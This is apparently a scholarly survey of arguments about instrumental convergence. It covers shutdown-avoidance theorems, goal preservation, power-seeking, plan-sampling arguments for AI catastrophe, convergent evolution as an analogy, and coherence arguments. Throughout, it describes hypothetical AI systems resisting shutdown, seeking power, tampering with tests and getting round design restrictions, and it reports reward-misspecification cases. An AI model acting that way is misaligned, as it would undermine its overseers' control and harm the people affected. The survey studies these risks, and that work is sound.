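Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or cognitive enhancement. An agent that makes itself more intelligent cannot foresee what it will later choose, so enhancement may leave more to chance. If the agent is new and disruptive, staying alive may also leave more to chance.

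A bias towards having more choices is not a bias towards survival either. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again, for at most five rounds. The agent has six possible plans, since it can take the safe option in any of the five rounds or never take it. Five of the six begin with pulling the trigger, so an agent equally likely to adopt any plan risks its life in the first round with probability 5/6. Gallow also doubts that killing off humanity would leave an agent with more choices, since other agents tend to force it to make decisions.

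The roulette game seems a poor guide to ordinary decisions, because it offers extra choices only to those who gamble. Usually, an agent must survive to make further choices, and having spare energy lets it do more. If most real decisions are like that, the bias towards further choices favours staying alive and gaining resources after all. Gallow does not claim to know how typical his examples are, because he sees no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions an agent might face.

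His result about single choices is also weaker evidence than it looks. Resources are supposed to be convergent because they help with later choices, but a one-off decision has none. In that model, extra energy is just another feature of a world, which the agent may like or dislike.

Some people suggested to Gallow that a superintelligence would pursue resources because it could get them at little cost. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the costs low already assumes something about the agent's desires. This is less convincing when the cost is time. An agent that can secure an electricity supply in a minute gives up less than one that needs a year, almost regardless of what else it would do with the time.

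### Whether an agent has to keep its goal

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler reject the one item on the list that Gallow's model supports. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, because it is supposed to hold for agents with almost any ends.

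Southan, Ward and Semler conclude that an agent that abandons its goal does not, by doing so, fail to take a required means to a goal it has. Suppose the paperclip agent runs its factories well all morning, then drops its goal at noon. If it lets the factories rust that afternoon, it isn't neglecting any goal it has, because it no longer wants paperclips.

An obvious reply is that the agent went wrong at noon. It still wanted there to be paperclips in the afternoon, and it did something that would prevent them. A critic quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* wrote down the kind of preferences that this reply assumes:

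E[V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + … ]

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the states of the world at successive times, V₀ is the agent's present way of valuing states, and E is the expected value. Suppose the factories make 10 paperclips an hour and have three hours left to run. By the values the agent has at noon, keeping the goal is worth 30 and dropping it is worth nothing. But if the agent scored each hour only by the values it held in that hour, it could switch to making 10 staples an hour, come to value staples as it now values paperclips, and still score 30, so it would have no reason to refuse the switch.

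Gallow assumes that wanting something now includes wanting it to happen after one has stopped wanting it. The agent in his model ranks whole worlds, including everything that follows a rewrite of its desires, by the desires it has when it decides. Southan, Ward and Semler don't share this assumption. In their timing argument, an agent is bound by a goal only while it has that goal.

One participant in the discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* thought the disagreement was only about the word "goal". This participant fears agents that want something the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. Someone who cares about murder that way presumably also cares about not becoming a murderer tomorrow. The critic who supplied the formula expects developers to build AI systems with such preferences, because humans are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for building very useful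 systems that are not. If that is right, rationality may not require an agent to keep its goal, but we should still expect many agents to try. Gallow's result is compatible with this, since a probability of 2/3 describes a tendency, not a requirement.

### What it means to promote a goal

Philosophers have long argued that some things are worth having whatever one's goals are, usually for more hopeful purposes than Bostrom's. John Rawls thought any reasonable person would want certain primary goods, and used this to defend principles of justice. On a common reading of Kant, everyone has a reason to want a world in which people sometimes help one another, because anyone may need help. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin compares these arguments with Bostrom's and asks what "promoting a goal" means in them.

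On the natural account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved than some baseline would. Doing nothing fails as that baseline in some cases. Sharadin imagines a job applicant who will get the post only by doing nothing. Doing nothing plainly promotes the applicant's goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

Comparing the chance of success after an action with the chance just before it also fails. Suppose the applicant gets the job and now wants tenure. There is an 88% probability that the new lecturer will publish regularly, which gives a 95% chance of tenure, and a 10% probability of publishing sporadically, which gives a 75% chance. There is also a 2% probability of publishing nothing, which gives almost no chance. Before the lecturer decides, the overall chance is:

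0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.911

Publishing sporadically would lower this to 0.75, so it would count as working against tenure, even though it is far better than publishing nothing.

Sharadin proposes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. Publishing sporadically promotes tenure compared with publishing nothing, but not compared with publishing regularly. The claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal is then incomplete, because it does not name the alternative. Building a power station may promote the river agent's goal compared with doing nothing, but not compared with installing filters. Sharadin argues that neither this account of promotion nor a rival account based on fit supports Bostrom's alarming conclusion. Even if such reasons to acquire resources exist, he thinks they are probably very weak.

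Defenders of convergence can fill the gap by specifying the alternative to a strategy. The LessWrong article's definition already does this by comparing a strategy with the best plan that doesn't use it. This makes the claim clear, but its defenders still have to show that it holds for extreme amounts of resources, not just moderate ones.

### From a useful means to a catastrophe

Thorstad is mainly concerned with how much power an agent would seek. The argument for catastrophe requires a claim he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. According to this claim, many intelligent agents would probably pursue something such as power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

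*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that when an agent has several goals, survival can help with one of them without helping with its goals as a whole. A river agent that also wanted to obey its operators would have reasons both to stay switched on and to let them switch it off.

The usual argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that people will build misaligned AI systems, meaning ones with goals that humans would not want them to have, and that these systems will seek power on a catastrophic scale. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly a threat. A dangerous system would have to care far too little about humans losing power, or value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that loss.

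Researchers have found AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another learned to open chests with keys, but collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad regards the second failure as typical of simple systems and thinks that language models, with their broad training, are much less likely to make such mistakes. He tested this with an example of Stuart Russell's, in which a superintelligence ordered to find a quick cure for cancer gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would do this, and it refused on moral grounds.

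The refusal is weak evidence about what an agent would do. GPT-4o may have understood what people want, but a system can understand that and still pursue something else. But the point about degrees does not depend on the test. The existence of such errors does not show that they would grow as systems became more capable, so anyone who predicts catastrophe has to explain why they would.

### What the shutdown theorem leaves out

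Thorstad has other objections to Turner and colleagues' theorem that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. The theorem would help explain why an agent already trying to take over would be hard to stop, but it does not show that an agent would want to take over. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would also gather resources at the expense of others. But they define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and an agent might want that ability in order to save whales.

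Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result about regions an agent is indifferent to comes closer to filling this gap, but only under the assumptions of their model.

Thorstad also proposes that engineers could trick a shutdown-avoiding agent by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that at least as many rearrangements of the agent's rewards favour going there as favour staying outside. If counting rearrangements were a good guide to behaviour, engineers could make dangerous agents harmless by giving them access to Dreamland.

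A sophisticated agent might realise that the states in Dreamland are very similar and value them about equally. Thorstad sympathises with this reply, but he thinks it also undermines the original theorem. If a thousand ways of counting sheep can matter as little as a single shutdown state, we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of states. A defender could answer that people will give AI systems goals concerning rivers and factories, so differences in the outside world will matter more to those systems than differences between sheep. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about goals, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need so few such assumptions.

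Thorstad's remaining objection is to treating the rearrangements as equally likely. He supposes that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four acts, and 18 give the highest number to a crime. It would be absurd to conclude that he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, because neither his upbringing nor his capacity for moral learning assigned the numbers at random. He argues that a superintelligent agent with imperfect but reasonable training would not acquire its values at random either.

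How far this comparison holds depends on how much training an AI system is like bringing up a child. Rob Bensinger (2023), in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, argues that raising an AI system like a human would not be enough to make it turn out like one, because it would lack a lot of complicated machinery in the human brain. Thorstad may therefore be too optimistic about training, but Bensinger's reply still relies on a claim about how AI systems acquire their values that does not follow from the theorem.

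### Dangerous plans and the agents that choose them

Bensinger thinks the danger comes from ambitious tasks themselves, not from anything peculiar to agents. He imagines picking a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, with shorter plans more likely, and knowing only that it would achieve something far beyond present human ability, such as building software that runs a fast emulation of a human brain. He expects that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone. A plan for such a hard task usually involves gaining knowledge and technology that could do great damage, and it is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes threats. Humans depend on resources such as food, water and sunlight, and they could be a threat because they might build a rival AI.

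Turner replies in his essay *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* that Bostrom's thesis is about most goals, while Bensinger's claim is about most of the plans that would achieve one difficult goal. He argues that neither can be used to predict what an AI system will do without an assumption about how the system chooses.

Suppose the river agent has 100 plans for cleaning the whole river, and 99 of them drive people from their homes. The best of those has a 90% chance of success, and the one harmless plan has an 80% chance. If the agent picks a plan at random, it will almost certainly drive people out, and if it cares only about success, it certainly will. But if it refuses to drive anyone out, it will choose the harmless plan. The ten percentage points it gives up are its *alignment tax*, the performance it loses by acting safely. How the agent makes decisions determines whether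 it accepts this loss, the size of which depends on the river and the available technology.

Turner agrees that if a task could not be done without harm, the task itself would be the problem. He also does not rule out a more modest version of Bensinger's claim, that training that rewards success strongly enough tends to produce agents that choose harmful plans, largely because there are so many harmful plans.

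Bensinger holds that current machine learning is on course to produce systems that resemble randomly chosen plans more than the plans of a civilisation of human geniuses. A commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* questioned the idea of random sampling, on the grounds that training neural networks favours simple solutions, but wasn't sure how much this mattered to the argument.

A reader of *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* defended Bensinger's way of reasoning with an example from physics. An open door connects two equal containers of gas. Almost no arrangement of the particles puts more than 55% of them on one side, which is enough to explain why someone who slides the door shut will fail to trap more than 55% on the left. A device that tracked the particles and moved the door extremely quickly could do it, but the simple explanation is still right. Likewise,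 if nearly all successful plans are deadly, that may be enough to explain why a real AI system's plan would be deadly. The reader claimed only that Turner's argument had not ruled out that AI is like the gas.

Whether an AI system's choice of plan is like the gas seems to depend on how well developers can control that choice. Developers try to train systems to reject harmful plans, whereas a person closing the door doesn't try to sort particles. If the training has little effect, the share of plans that are deadly is a good guide to what will happen. If it works well, the system would choose a harmless plan even if 99% of plans were deadly.

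### Untrue, or true but little help in prediction

The timing argument challenges the truth of the thesis, because it denies that rational agents must preserve their goals to achieve them. Gallow's results also bear on its truth, since he finds no general tendency towards most of the other means on Bostrom's list. If Sharadin's more basic objection is right, Bostrom's claim about resources is neither true nor false until someone says which alternatives resources are supposed to be better than.

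Even a true claim about convergence may predict very little. Gallow notes that if you ask people for a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, because they favour round numbers. But they are still unlikely to pick 500,000,000. In the same way, an AI system could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, yet unlikely to do either.

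Thorstad's objection about rearrangements and Turner's about choosing between plans also concern prediction. Both writers allow that a theorem or a count of plans may be correct, but they argue that a forecast also requires knowing how training shapes an agent's values and decisions. Thorstad concludes that the argument for catastrophe needs more substantive assumptions about AI systems than its defenders have often supposed.

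None of this shows that AI systems are safe, and Turner says he is not arguing that they are. Training could produce either power-seeking or harmless systems, whether or not most possible goals give a reason to seek power. Gallow concludes that to understand the danger, researchers will have to find out what desires, if any, future AI systems are likely to have.

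## The case that the environment decides what converges

Modern sharks and dolphins have much the same body shape, but their distant ancestors looked nothing alike. Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023), in *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*, attribute the similarity to life in water. Both animals hunt fish and need to swim fast without wasting energy, and few body shapes allow this. Anyone who understood hydrodynamics could have predicted roughly that shape. Kulveit and Hadshar also imagine the reverse, in which alien scientists have only digital models of Earth's animals and some of their evolutionary history. They guess that the aliens could work out a fair amount of physics from cases where unrelated animals had become alike.

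Gallow and Thorstad object that we cannot predict what an agent will do by counting possible goals. If the environment determines what converges, a forecaster could study the pressures on agents instead of their goals. This would work only if similar pressures usually lead to similar results.

### Landscapes and basins

At the 1932 International Congress of Genetics, the geneticist Sewall Wright used a map to explain his mathematical theory without technical language, as Gavrilets recounts in *Navigating the Landscape of Complexity*. Each point on the map is a possible design for an organism, and similar designs lie close together. The height of each point is the design's fitness, or how well it survives and reproduces. Selection moves a population uphill because better variants replace worse ones. The climb ends at a peak, where every small change reduces fitness. A higher peak may be nearby,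 but selection alone can't take the population there if the designs in between are less fit.

Wright thought that chance could carry a population across such a valley, because gene frequencies drift at random in small groups. *A Critique of Sewall Wright's Shifting Balance Theory of Evolution* describes his proposal that drift moves a local group into the valley, making it less fit for a while, and selection then moves it up a new peak.

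A peak's basin is the set of starting designs from which selection leads to that peak. For sharks and dolphins, Kulveit and Hadshar describe the basin as hunting fish in water in a certain way. Selection moves any animal in the basin towards the streamlined shape but may not change other features, so dolphins still breathe air. If a landscape has only one peak, every starting point is in its basin, and a population ends up there whatever its history. With many peaks, two populations under identical pressures can end up with different designs.

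### One peak or many

The NK model shows what makes a landscape smooth or rugged. According to *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (2025), Kauffman, Levin and Weinberger proposed it in the late 1980s. A genome has N genes, and each gene has two variants, 0 and 1. Each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own variant and on the variants of K other genes. The modeller draws these contributions at random, and the fitness of a genome s is their average, which *Local Optima Networks* (2014) writes as:

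Φ(s) = (1/N) × Σ φᵢ(sᵢ, and the K genes that affect gene i)

With only two genes, we can list every design. The table shows one possible landscape where the genes contribute independently and one where they interact.

| Genome | Fitness with K = 0 | Fitness with K = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 01 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 11 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

With K = 0, variant 1 is better for each gene whichever variant the other gene has, so a climber that changes one gene at a time reaches 11 from anywhere. With K = 1, both 00 and 11 are peaks. A climber that starts at 00 is stuck, because changing either gene alone makes it less fit, even though changing both would make it fitter. A climber that starts at 01 could reach either peak, depending on which gene changes first.

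The same holds for longer genomes. With K = 0 there is always a single peak, and *Models of Extinction* points out that a population can reach it from any starting point through improvements alone. At the other extreme, K = N − 1, every gene affects every other, so changing one gene gives the genome a completely new random fitness. A genome is a peak if it is fitter than its N neighbours, the genomes that differ from it by one gene. Any of these N + 1 genomes is equally likely to be the fittest, so the probability is 1/(N + 1). There are 2^N genomes, so the expected number of peaks is:

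2^N / (N + 1)

For N = 10 this is 1,024/11, or about 93. Climbers that start in different places will usually end in different places.

Most real problems presumably lie somewhere between these extremes. *Effect of group organization on the performance of cooperative processes* (2016) examined one landscape with N = 16 and K = 5 and found 296 peaks, where K = 0 would give one and K = 15 would give about 3,855 on average. The lesser peaks on this landscape were on average 81% as high as the highest one, while the average genome was only 60% as high. Climbers there would usually do much better than a random design, and might reach similar heights with different genomes. Those genomes could still be partly alike. When K is small, the highest peaks share many gene variants, according to *From Royal Road to Epistatic Road for Variable Length Evolution Algorithm* (2007).

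The model therefore connects convergence to how much the value of one feature depends on the others. We can't use it to estimate how repeatable evolution has been, because its landscapes are random and nobody knows what K would be for a real organism such as a fish.

### Gould and Conway Morris

In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life and letting it run again. He expected any replay to take "a pathway radically different from the road actually taken" (quoted in *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*). He thought each outcome depends on the whole series of events before it, so a major change at any step would have altered the result. Contingency was his term for this dependence on accidents of history.

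*Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* connects Gould's argument to interactions between mutations. The order of events matters if a mutation helps only in the presence of an earlier one, but there is no meaningful contingency if each mutation has the same effect on fitness whatever came before it. In the NK model, the first case corresponds to K > 0 and the second to K = 0.

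Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, argues the opposite, that evolution has surprisingly few options and is highly predictable. He even calls something very like a human an evolutionary inevitability. His evidence is the many convergences at every level of biology. Frogs in Madagascar and Asia independently evolved similar forms for burrowing and for living in trees, on rocks and in fast streams. Madagascar's poisonous frogs have no counterpart in Asia, but they closely resemble the poison-arrow frogs of tropical America. The rotating motor that drives flagella evolved separately in bacteria and archaea, the two main groups of single-celled organisms without nuclei. He also counts at least two separate origins of flight, and possibly four, among the theropods, the dinosaur group that includes birds.

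A follower of Gould could reply that all these theropods already walked on two legs, and many had feathers, so flight may have been likely only for animals of that kind. Conway Morris anticipates this objection. He asks how likely theropods were to evolve, and points to *Effigia*, a reptile from a different branch that independently came to resemble one. But *Effigia* and the theropods were both reptiles with four limbs and a backbone, so the same objection applies to the body plan they shared. Conway Morris accepts that this regress is a difficulty, and he looks for convergence at each earlier stage.

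Some of those stages seem to have happened only once. Current evidence suggests that mitochondria, the structures that release energy in complex cells, descend from a single bacterium that came to live inside another cell. Conway Morris replies that there may have been several such events, and that later convergence could have hidden the signs of them. That is possible, but the possibility isn't evidence for several events. A single origin is also weak evidence for Gould's side, because the first lineage to find a good solution may spread so widely that it leaves no room for a second.

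### Twelve populations of bacteria

An experiment can avoid that last difficulty by keeping the lineages apart. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one ancestor. According to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*, the populations have lived ever since in separate vessels of sugary broth, which his laboratory renews every day. The laboratory also freezes samples, so researchers can revive earlier generations and compare them with later ones.

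Much of what followed was convergent. All twelve populations came to grow faster in the broth than their ancestor, and their cells became larger. Lenski at first thought the populations were all following the same path, according to *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025).

The broth also contains citrate, a second possible food source, but *E. coli* normally can't use it when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations, none of the twelve populations evolved the ability. Just before generation 31,500, bacteria that could feed weakly on citrate appeared in one population. Shortly after generation 33,000, descendants that were much better at it became the majority, and the population grew several-fold. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, reported that after 30 years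 it was still the only population to do so, although the others had citrate too.

Evolving citrate use might have required one extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or earlier mutations in this population might have made it possible. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested these explanations by replaying evolution from different points in the population's history. Under the first explanation, bacteria from every point should have been equally likely to evolve citrate use, while under the second, later bacteria should have been more likely to do so.

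*The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) reports that no citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples were significantly more likely to produce them, though they still did so very rarely. Blount concluded that one or more earlier mutations had raised the rate at which citrate users arose. He sequenced the genomes and found that the final step was an accidental duplication of a stretch of DNA, which placed an unused gene for importing citrate next to a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present. Further copies of the new arrangement then strengthened the ability to use citrate.

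Minnich and Hovde dispute the usual reading of the experiment, saying that the absence of other citrate users gives an "impression" of contingency. The long wait would be weak evidence on its own, because a rare mutation could also explain it. The replays are much better evidence, because they show that the bacteria's chance of evolving citrate use depended on which point in the population's history they came from.

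Conway Morris accepts this result but calls the contingency "genuine, but of only parochial relevance". He notes that most other micro-organisms can use citrate, and that *E. coli* in the wild can too if it carries the right plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. The plasmid example supports him less than he suggests, because a bacterium that acquires a ready-made gene from another has not found the solution independently. But he is right that the answer depends on how broad the question is. There was never much doubt that some microbe would eat citrate, but whether a particular population would do so within 30,000 generations depended on its history.

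Convergence and contingency can also occur in the same experiment. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* found both extreme parallelism and frequent contingency in starving bacteria. The paper separates two senses of "contingency" that people often confuse. A contingent event can be one that is possible but unlikely, or one that depends on an earlier event and may be quite likely once that event has happened.

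### Which environments produce minds

For a forecast about AI, convergence in intelligence matters more than convergence in body shape. Kulveit and Hadshar note that some form of higher intelligence evolved several times, in primates, the crow family, whales and dolphins, and elephants. These animals are all social, which fits one hypothesis about why they became intelligent. If an animal's surroundings stay equally complicated, it soon gains little from a bigger brain. But if the most important part of its surroundings is other minds, each improvement in one animal makes things harder for the rest, and a race for greater intelligence can follow. Biologists have not settled on this explanation, and octopuses are a problem for it because they are good at solving puzzles but most live alone.

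Octopuses also suggest that an environment can lead very different animals to similar abilities without making them think in similar ways. Like crows and apes, octopuses learn, explore and manipulate objects skilfully. But their last common ancestor with crows and apes lived more than 500 million years ago, and most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms.

A formal model gives a more exact account of when an environment favours cognition at all. Cameron Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, compare two jellyfish. One swims briskly all the time, which protects it from predators but wastes energy. The other has touch sensors and flees only when it seems to have detected a predator. Sensing is better than ignoring the world if this quantity is positive:

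b(1 − p)r − c·p·m − k·y

Here p is the probability that a predator is present, b is what the jellyfish gains by not fleeing needlessly, and r is the probability that it correctly stays put when no predator is there. The second term subtracts the harm from missed predators, where c is the harm from one miss and m is the probability of a miss. The last term is what the jellyfish gives up to have sensors of quality y.

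In one of their examples, b is 10, p is 0.25, c is 35 and k is 0.15. Suppose a jellyfish with a simple sensor (y = 1) judges correctly 69% of the time, whether or not a predator is present. The quantity is then about 2.3, so sensing spreads through the population. If predators become deadlier and c doubles to 70, the quantity falls to about −0.4, and jellyfish that ignore the world replace the ones that sense it. But if the population had already evolved a better sensor (y = 2), one that is right 84% of the time, before the predators changed, the quantity would be about 3.2, and selection would favour even better sensors because mistakes now do more harm. The same change in the environment can eliminate cognition or improve it, depending on the population's history.

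Environments also differ in whether they favour general or specialised minds. In *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*, Turner, Arumugam and colleagues contrast chimpanzees, which have at least 20 foraging techniques, with koalas, which eat only gum leaves. They model an agent that can store only a limited amount of information about its surroundings. If one reward is to its left and another to its right, the agent needs one bit of information to know when to change direction. With less, it has to choose one direction and give up the other reward.

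They also tested agents on a small grid where a goal could appear in either of two places. When one goal was easier to reach, agents with little capacity specialised in it, especially if it also appeared more often. When the goals were equally easy and equally common, these agents divided their moves between the two. Agents with enough capacity learned to reach both. Agents with different capacities can therefore respond differently to the same tasks, so knowing the tasks is not enough to predict what kind of mind will develop.

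### Every convergence depends on something

Kulveit and Hadshar generalise from cases like these, arguing that every instance of convergent evolution depends on some prior condition. Sharks and dolphins converged on one shape, but both already had backbones. Squid and octopuses also hunt in the sea, under the same laws of physics, but look very different. Many groups of plants have independently evolved into trees, but all of them already had internal vessels for carrying water.

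On this view, calling a feature convergent or contingent is incomplete without saying what its convergence depends on, that is, where the edges of the basin are. Gould and Conway Morris can then both be right about different stages of the same history. Whether a lineage enters a basin may depend on an accident, but once it is inside, selection leaves little room for another outcome.

Kulveit and Hadshar apply this to several features that AI researchers often assume capable systems will share, including coherent goals, self-preservation and the search for power. They think some of these basins may not extend to advanced AI. Even where they do, the pressure to converge may be one of many and too weak to have much effect. Agency is one of their examples. Many animals behave as if they have goals, but to predict an animal's behaviour you usually also need to know its instincts, habits and limitations.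 They guess that acting coherently requires a lot of information processing, and that for most animals the benefit doesn't justify it.

Some limits to convergence on power-seeking are already visible. In the example based on Turner and colleagues' work, only patient agents clearly favoured the hub. Agents with limited goals, such as cleaning a single stretch of river, may also have less reason to seek power.

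This way of thinking risks explaining any outcome, because we can always say afterwards that two systems became alike because both were in the basin, or didn't because at least one was outside it. It yields a prediction only if someone says in advance where the basin's edges are. Kulveit and Hadshar admit that the edges are often hard to find, and suggest guessing at a pressure and its basin, then checking whether the expected feature appears throughout the basin.

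Kulveit and Hadshar also suggest looking for features that recur in very different kinds of system, because a convergence that depends on fewer conditions is more likely to include AI. For example, multicellular life evolved independently at least 11 times, and human economies also developed a division of labour. They propose that the common pressure is the advantage of specialising and trading. The basin's edges would then depend partly on how easily one individual can become more capable and how hard it is for individuals to coordinate. AI systems might be outside this basin, because developers can enlarge a single model with more computing power, which nobody can do to a person. Kulveit and Hadshar still think groups of language models might form larger systems, much as cells did.

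### The landscape for AI

The closest thing AI has to fitness is the training objective, the score that training is meant to raise, such as how well a language model predicts the next word or how often an agent completes a task. The data and tasks correspond to the water in which sharks and dolphins evolved. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* applies the idea to the concepts that AI systems learn. It expects convergence when learners have similar data, face similar pressures and try to do similar things, and when there are only a few good solutions. The design of the network may then be like the backbone, something that convergence depends on without anyone noticing.

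The market is a second environment that shapes agents. Developers keep and extend the models that customers will pay for and drop the others. This selection can work against the training objective. An agent rewarded only for finishing tasks might learn to avoid interruption, but customers would probably not want a system that resists being switched off. The market can remove such a tendency only if somebody notices it. Competitors also change what customers will pay for as they improve their own models.

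The analogy with evolution fails partly because every living thing descends from ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce, while an AI system can score well in training without ever having to protect itself. *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* argues that evolved and designed agents will therefore tend to have very different motivations. This is a good reason not to infer from animals that AI systems will value survival for its own sake, but it doesn't answer Omohundro, whose argument is about survival as a means to other goals.

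The search also works differently in AI development. In the NK model, a climber changes one gene at a time, and a peak is a design that no single change would improve. *From Royal Road to Epistatic Road for Variable Length Evolution Algorithm* notes that what counts as a peak depends on which designs count as neighbours. Training usually adjusts very many of a network's parameters at once, so it may escape places where a one-gene climber would be stuck. Engineers can also cross valleys deliberately, by redesigning a system or starting again. These differences could make AI development less dependent on history than evolution is, although they don't guarantee that only one good solution exists.

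Common descent is a further difficulty. Present models are more like one population that divided recently than like Lenski's twelve separate populations, so if they all turn out alike, that is little evidence of how wide a range of starting points leads to the same outcome.

Kulveit and Hadshar think evolution is informative about AI, though they agree that biology is very different. Over billions of years, evolution has shaped how organisms control behaviour and process information, as well as their bodies. If cultures, technologies and very different lineages all arrived at the same solution, the pressure behind it may be general enough to affect AI.

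How much of the convergence among animals carries over to AI depends on what caused it. Brains and senses use a lot of energy. A blowfly's retina uses 8% of the fly's energy, according to Turner, Morgan and Griffiths. If animals are only weakly goal-directed because thinking takes so much energy, as Kulveit and Hadshar suspect, then AI systems with cheap and plentiful computing power could pursue their goals much more consistently than any animal has.

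## The case that capable agents come to think alike

David Krueger's essay *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* examines the idea that AI systems tend to become more rational as they become more capable. A rational system, in this sense, considers all its options and picks the one that best serves its goal. Capable agents might also come to represent the world in similar ways, but they could do so without making decisions the same way, just as two people can use the same map when one plans every trip and the other wanders.

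### Whether systems become more rational with skill

Krueger's example is a program that learns to label pictures. Some pictures are ambiguous, so the program can't reach 100% accuracy just by predicting better. It could reach 100% if the test contained only cats, because it could answer "cat" every time. A system that pursued accuracy by any means would try to tamper with the test. In Krueger's experience, ordinary programs don't, even when they have the opportunity. The strong form of convergent rationality predicts that they would start to, given enough capacity and training pressure, and that developers who set out to build a harmless tool would end up with an agent.

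Krueger suspects the strong form is wrong. Omohundro argued that AI systems will want to make themselves more rational, but Krueger thinks this assumes a system that is already fairly rational. He expects imperfect agents to improve themselves up to some limit, much as someone who keeps adding 1 never reaches infinity.

The best argument he knows for convergence is that the simplest solution to a complicated enough task may contain a planner, so training that searches for simple solutions would tend to find planners. For example, a network that had to solve millions of different mazes might need less machinery to work out routes than to store them all.

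On the other hand, designers seem able to choose how rational a system is. They can build it to care only about its next step, or give it a fixed and faulty picture of its surroundings, but such limits may not hold. According to a blog post that a reader quoted in the discussion of Krueger's essay, OpenAI once trained simulated robots whose controllers had no memory, and its researchers believed that some of the robots stored information in the position of their arms. The researchers were guessing, but their explanation shows how an agent might use its environment to get round a restriction.

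The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in the same discussion that advanced AI will probably be goal-directed because people want things done, and building goal-directed systems is the only way they know to get AI to do them. They could also build systems like Google Maps, which finds routes without trying to make anyone arrive. Krueger agrees that these incentives are the larger source of risk, but he distinguishes them from convergent rationality, which is supposed to affect even systems that nobody meant to be agents. Shah suspects that this narrower claim is false.

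### The money pump

A coherence argument tries to show that capable agents must become expected-utility maximizers, because others could exploit any agent that is not one. Suppose the river agent has to choose one of three sites for a treatment plant. It prefers the north site to the middle one, the middle to the south, and the south to the north, and it would pay $1 each time to switch to a site it prefers. It holds the permit for the north site and has $300.

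| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | north + $1 | south | $299 |
| 2 | south + $1 | middle | $298 |
| 3 | middle + $1 | north | $297 |

After three trades the agent has the permit it started with and $3 less. After a hundred rounds it has no money. No utility function fits its preferences, because the south site would need a higher number than the north, the north a higher one than the middle, and the middle a higher one than the south.

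John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences obey a few axioms chooses as if it maximized expected utility. One axiom rules out circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If breaking any of the axioms exposed an agent to a sure loss, and capable agents avoided sure losses, then capable agents would all end up choosing as if they maximized expected utility.

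The weak point is an axiom called completeness, which requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose the river agent has no preference between 10 km of clean river and the return of 500 salmon. If it were indifferent, it would prefer 11 km to the salmon, because 11 km is better than 10. But it may still have no preference between 11 km and the salmon, in which case its preferences are incomplete. Someone torn between two careers may likewise stay torn when one offers slightly higher pay.

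Incomplete preferences can also lead to a loss. The agent starts with 10 km, swaps it for the salmon, and then swaps the salmon for 9 km, because it has no preference between the salmon and either distance. It ends up with 9 km when it could have kept 10. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), replies that such an agent can protect itself with a simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one it turned down earlier. Having given up 10 km, it refuses 9 km and keeps the salmon, so it avoids the loss even though its preferences remain incomplete. Adam Bales, in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), likewise rejects the claim that an agent that avoids exploitation must act as if it maximizes expected utility.

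Thornley's policy requires a memory of past offers, so a forgetful agent could still lose. But a capable agent would presumably have that memory, in which case the threat of a sure loss gives it no reason to complete its preferences. Someone who expects capable agents to become expected-utility maximizers needs a different argument.

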